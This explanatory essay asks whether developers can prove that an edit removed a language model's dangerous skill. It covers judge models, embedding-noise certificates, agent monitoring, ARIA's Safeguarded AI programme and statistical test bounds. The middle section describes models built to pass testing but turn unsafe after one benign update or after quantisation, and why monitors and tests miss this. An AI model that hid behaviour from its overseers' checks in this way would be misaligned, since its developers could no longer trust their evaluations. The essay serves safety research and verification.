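Suppose a developer claims that an edit removed a language model's ability to help with a dangerous task. To prove this, the developer would need a definition of "help" that a program can apply. The proof would also have to cover the requests people actually write and still hold after the developer next changes the model.

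### Defining the dangerous task

Certified removal results cover skills that follow exact rules, such as a count of quotation marks. Whether an answer helps with a dangerous task is a matter of judgement, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically extend to such cases. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that how much harm advice does can depend on many facts about the world that aren't in the text. They consider requiring that a model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

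A developer could instead use a second neural network as a judge, and the proof would then be about the judge's verdicts. Suppose the original model could give 1,000 different harmful answers and the judge recognises 980 of them. A proof that the judge never flags the edited model's answers rules out those 980 but leaves the other 20 possible. If the developer chooses the edit to satisfy the judge, the edit may make those 20 more likely. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law (a good measure tends to stop being good once it becomes a target).

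The proof would also have to cover the judge's computation. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) scored answers with Llama Guard 3, a judge with 8 billion parameters. The provers described earlier already have difficulty with far smaller transformers.

Writing the definition as a formal rule removes the need for a judge, but the rule may not mean what its author intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from English into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

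Rules about actions are easier to state than rules about content. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves claims about what an AI agent can do through its software interface. It excludes properties such as truthfulness and non-manipulation because checking them requires interpreting the model's output. A rule that stops an agent from ordering a chemical would not stop a chatbot from explaining how to use one.

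### Small noise and rewritten prompts

In the softmax transformer that Uddin and colleagues studied, changing one token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the radius for which they proved removal.

Enlarging the region would not close this gap, even with a better prover. An attack found the removed skill at a radius of 0.03, about a hundredth of the distance to the nearest other prompt. Any region of this shape large enough to contain a second prompt therefore also contains inputs where the skill survives. The claim might still be true of every real prompt, because no prompt produces the vectors the attack found. Proving it would take a region that fits the real prompts more closely, as the exact solver's region does for tiny transformers that read six tokens.

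Uddin and colleagues propose a certificate based on the number of changed tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants with one changed token, few enough for a developer to test them all. It has about 480 billion variants with two changed tokens and more than 10¹⁷ with three. Rewording a request can change nearly every token and the length of the prompt, so even a certificate for three changed tokens would not cover most rewordings.

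A certificate for embedding noise lets a developer claim that small numerical disturbances don't bring the removed skill back, but it doesn't support the same claim about rephrased requests.

### Whether the guarantee survives an update

Developers often continue training a model after testing it. Bakman and colleagues prove that even unlimited testing cannot certify that a model will stay safe after one more training step. Two networks can give the same output on every input and still respond differently to training, because their weights differ.

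Suppose a network with two weights computes w₁ × w₂ × x and has an unwanted skill if its output at x = 1 exceeds 1.5. We then take one step of gradient descent toward a target of 1.1 for that output, slightly above its current value. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output at x = 1 before | 1 | 1 |
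| Weights after the step | 1.01 and 1.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 |
| Output at x = 1 after | 1.02 | 2.00 |

Both networks return x for every input before the update, but the skill appears in the second one afterwards. Before the update, neither a test nor a proof about behaviour on all inputs can distinguish the networks, because they behave identically. A developer has to analyse the weights to tell which one is fragile.

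The general proof does the same with matrices. It multiplies one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse, so the two cancel. With the right matrix, a single training step on almost any data produces a chosen bad answer. The number of bad answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the network's number of hidden neurons.

Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to behave well until they were updated once on 32 ordinary instructions. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. AdvBench is a set of 500 harmful requests. The forgotten facts are about fictitious authors.

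| | Original, before | Original, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers on AdvBench | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Correct trivia answers | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Score for recalling forgotten facts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effect depended on the update. When the training step instead used mathematics problems, the fragile model still answered 92.3% of the AdvBench requests safely. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. The fragile language models also don't match the originals exactly, so thorough enough testing might tell them apart.

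Certifying a range of weights, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do, can protect a guarantee from updates that stay within that range.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, raises a similar problem. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, they are about 0.13 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067. The safety margins in Uddin and colleagues' certificates allow only for the much smaller rounding errors of ordinary computation. A developer who quantises an edited model would therefore have to prove the claim again for the new weights. Bakman and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers built models that misbehave only after quantisation.

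### Agents that use tools

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and its input at each step can include web pages or files that its developer has never seen. Even a small chance of error per step adds up. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a proof whose assumptions fail with probability at most ε at each step, so the proved claim holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only about 37% after 1,000.

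According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, runtime monitoring, which checks an agent while it works, is the only approach in the survey that companies have shown working in production. Its guarantees cover one or a few steps. In one study of agents handling transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

Limits on actions can still hold after the model changes, because the software around the model enforces them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving, for example, that an agent can operate only within approved systems. However, the main theorem in *Containment Verification* applies to a mathematical description of the surrounding software rather than to the running Python code.

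### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what happens in the world, not just about a model's outputs. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model would include how other road users might move, and the specification would include avoiding collisions.

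They argue that testing is inadequate when people are trying to break a system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, and that better theory later reduced this to less than 0.4% per decade.

The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, without analyzing the neural network that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible.

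Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. They consider neural networks too messy to verify and expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. AI would turn what networks have learned into ordinary code with a proof attached, and secure hardware would run only code with such a proof. On this view, developers should replace a dangerous network instead of trying to certify edits to it.

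In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example in which a program converted a network that had learned addition into Python code, and a formal proof then established that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of conversion as a priority, but notes that it may work for only part of what a system knows. Similarly, a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how they recognise their mother.

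### The case that proof cannot reach real-world harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical world is not a system of symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain bugs but guaranteed nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

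Biology is even harder to model. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus is harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but expects it to help much less with models and measurements until it is superhuman, which would be too late.

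Even a correct proof may apply to a different system from the one in use. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet cannot check that the certified weights produced its answers.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another sceptic agrees that the biological models are far beyond current science. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks this software can't replace work on making general AI systems safe, partly because it couldn't compete with those systems.

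According to a reply posted with Dickson's essay, the essay criticizes a much broader claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make about DNA. They propose machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. The reply is right that this is far easier to prove. But someone still has to show that the list of prohibited sequences includes every dangerous one, and the proof can't do that. Similarly, a developer who replaces "help with a dangerous task" with a checkable rule has to show separately that the rule covers all such help.

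### What has changed since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple originally directed the programme. Its aims were to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA dropped plans to train specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In the programme's updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into verification tools and made cybersecurity its first application. According to ARIA's web page for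 the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of formal modelling. Still, they move the work towards software, where specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple suggests a verified firewall as the first demonstration. Other researchers are still working on modelling, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse.

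The two sides now agree on some of the difficulties. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Ammann also says that others need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in front of them, and Dickson made the same point about chatbots.

### Statistical guarantees that allow early stopping

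A developer who cannot prove that a skill is gone can still estimate an upper limit on how often it appears. The 3/n rule gives such a limit, but only if the tester fixes the number of tests in advance. A tester who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good can end up with a limit that is too low.

Asiaee avoids this with a method based on betting. For each possible failure rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on every test result, at odds that would be fair if m were the true rate. If m is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The tester can therefore rule out m as soon as the gambler reaches £20, however often the tester has looked at the results.

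Asiaee caps the bets so that each clean test multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1 + m/2. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes at least 6,000 clean tests, twice as many as under the 3/n rule. Asiaee also describes a simpler method that ignores how much the results vary and would take about 19 million.

Testers can also concentrate on suspected weaknesses and correct for this by giving those results less weight. Suppose a suspicious kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of ordinary requests. If the tester draws 30% of tests from these prompts and the rest from ordinary requests, 1,000 tests will include about 300 of the suspicious kind instead of one. Each failure among them counts as 0.0033 of a failure in the average. Asiaee proves that this correction works for choosing how to intervene on a model's internals, and it also applies to prompts if the tester knows how common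 each kind is. Targeted testing finds failures sooner but can slow down certification. In one of Asiaee's experiments, certifying a high score took 131 tests with targeting and 64 without.

### Estimating rare failures from a system's structure

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare failure by combining the failure rates of separate parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI systems. Suppose an edit fails to block one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter also misses one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, one dangerous request in a million gets past both. About 3,000 tests of each part with no failures would support this estimate, while testing the whole system directly would take about three million.

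The saving in tests depends on the two safeguards failing independently, which is doubtful when people are looking for ways around both. If the same disguise defeats both, the combined failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The developer could avoid assuming independence by testing the filter on 3,000 requests that had already got past the edit, but finding those requests by random sampling would again take about three million tests.

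Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability research might allow similar calculations within a single model, by dividing its computation into parts. The parts of a neural network interact much more than an edit and an external filter do, so independence would be harder to justify.

For each kind of evidence, the table gives a claim about the imagined edit that the evidence could support, and what the developer would still have to show.

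| Evidence | Possible claim | Still to show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for small embedding noise | "Small disturbances to these inputs don't restore the skill." | That reworded requests don't restore it either |
| Proof for all prompts, using a rule or judge | "No prompt up to this length produces an answer that the judge marks as harmful." | That the judge recognises all harmful answers, and that users get the certified weights |
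| Statistical limit | "With 95% confidence, the judge marks fewer than one answer in 1,000 as harmful." | That the judge is accurate, and that real requests resemble the test requests |
| Estimate from separate parts | "If the safeguards fail independently, a harmful answer gets through at most once in a million requests." | That the failures are independent |
| Proof about an agent's actions | "The agent cannot send data outside approved systems." | That the rules cover every dangerous action, and that the running software matches its description |
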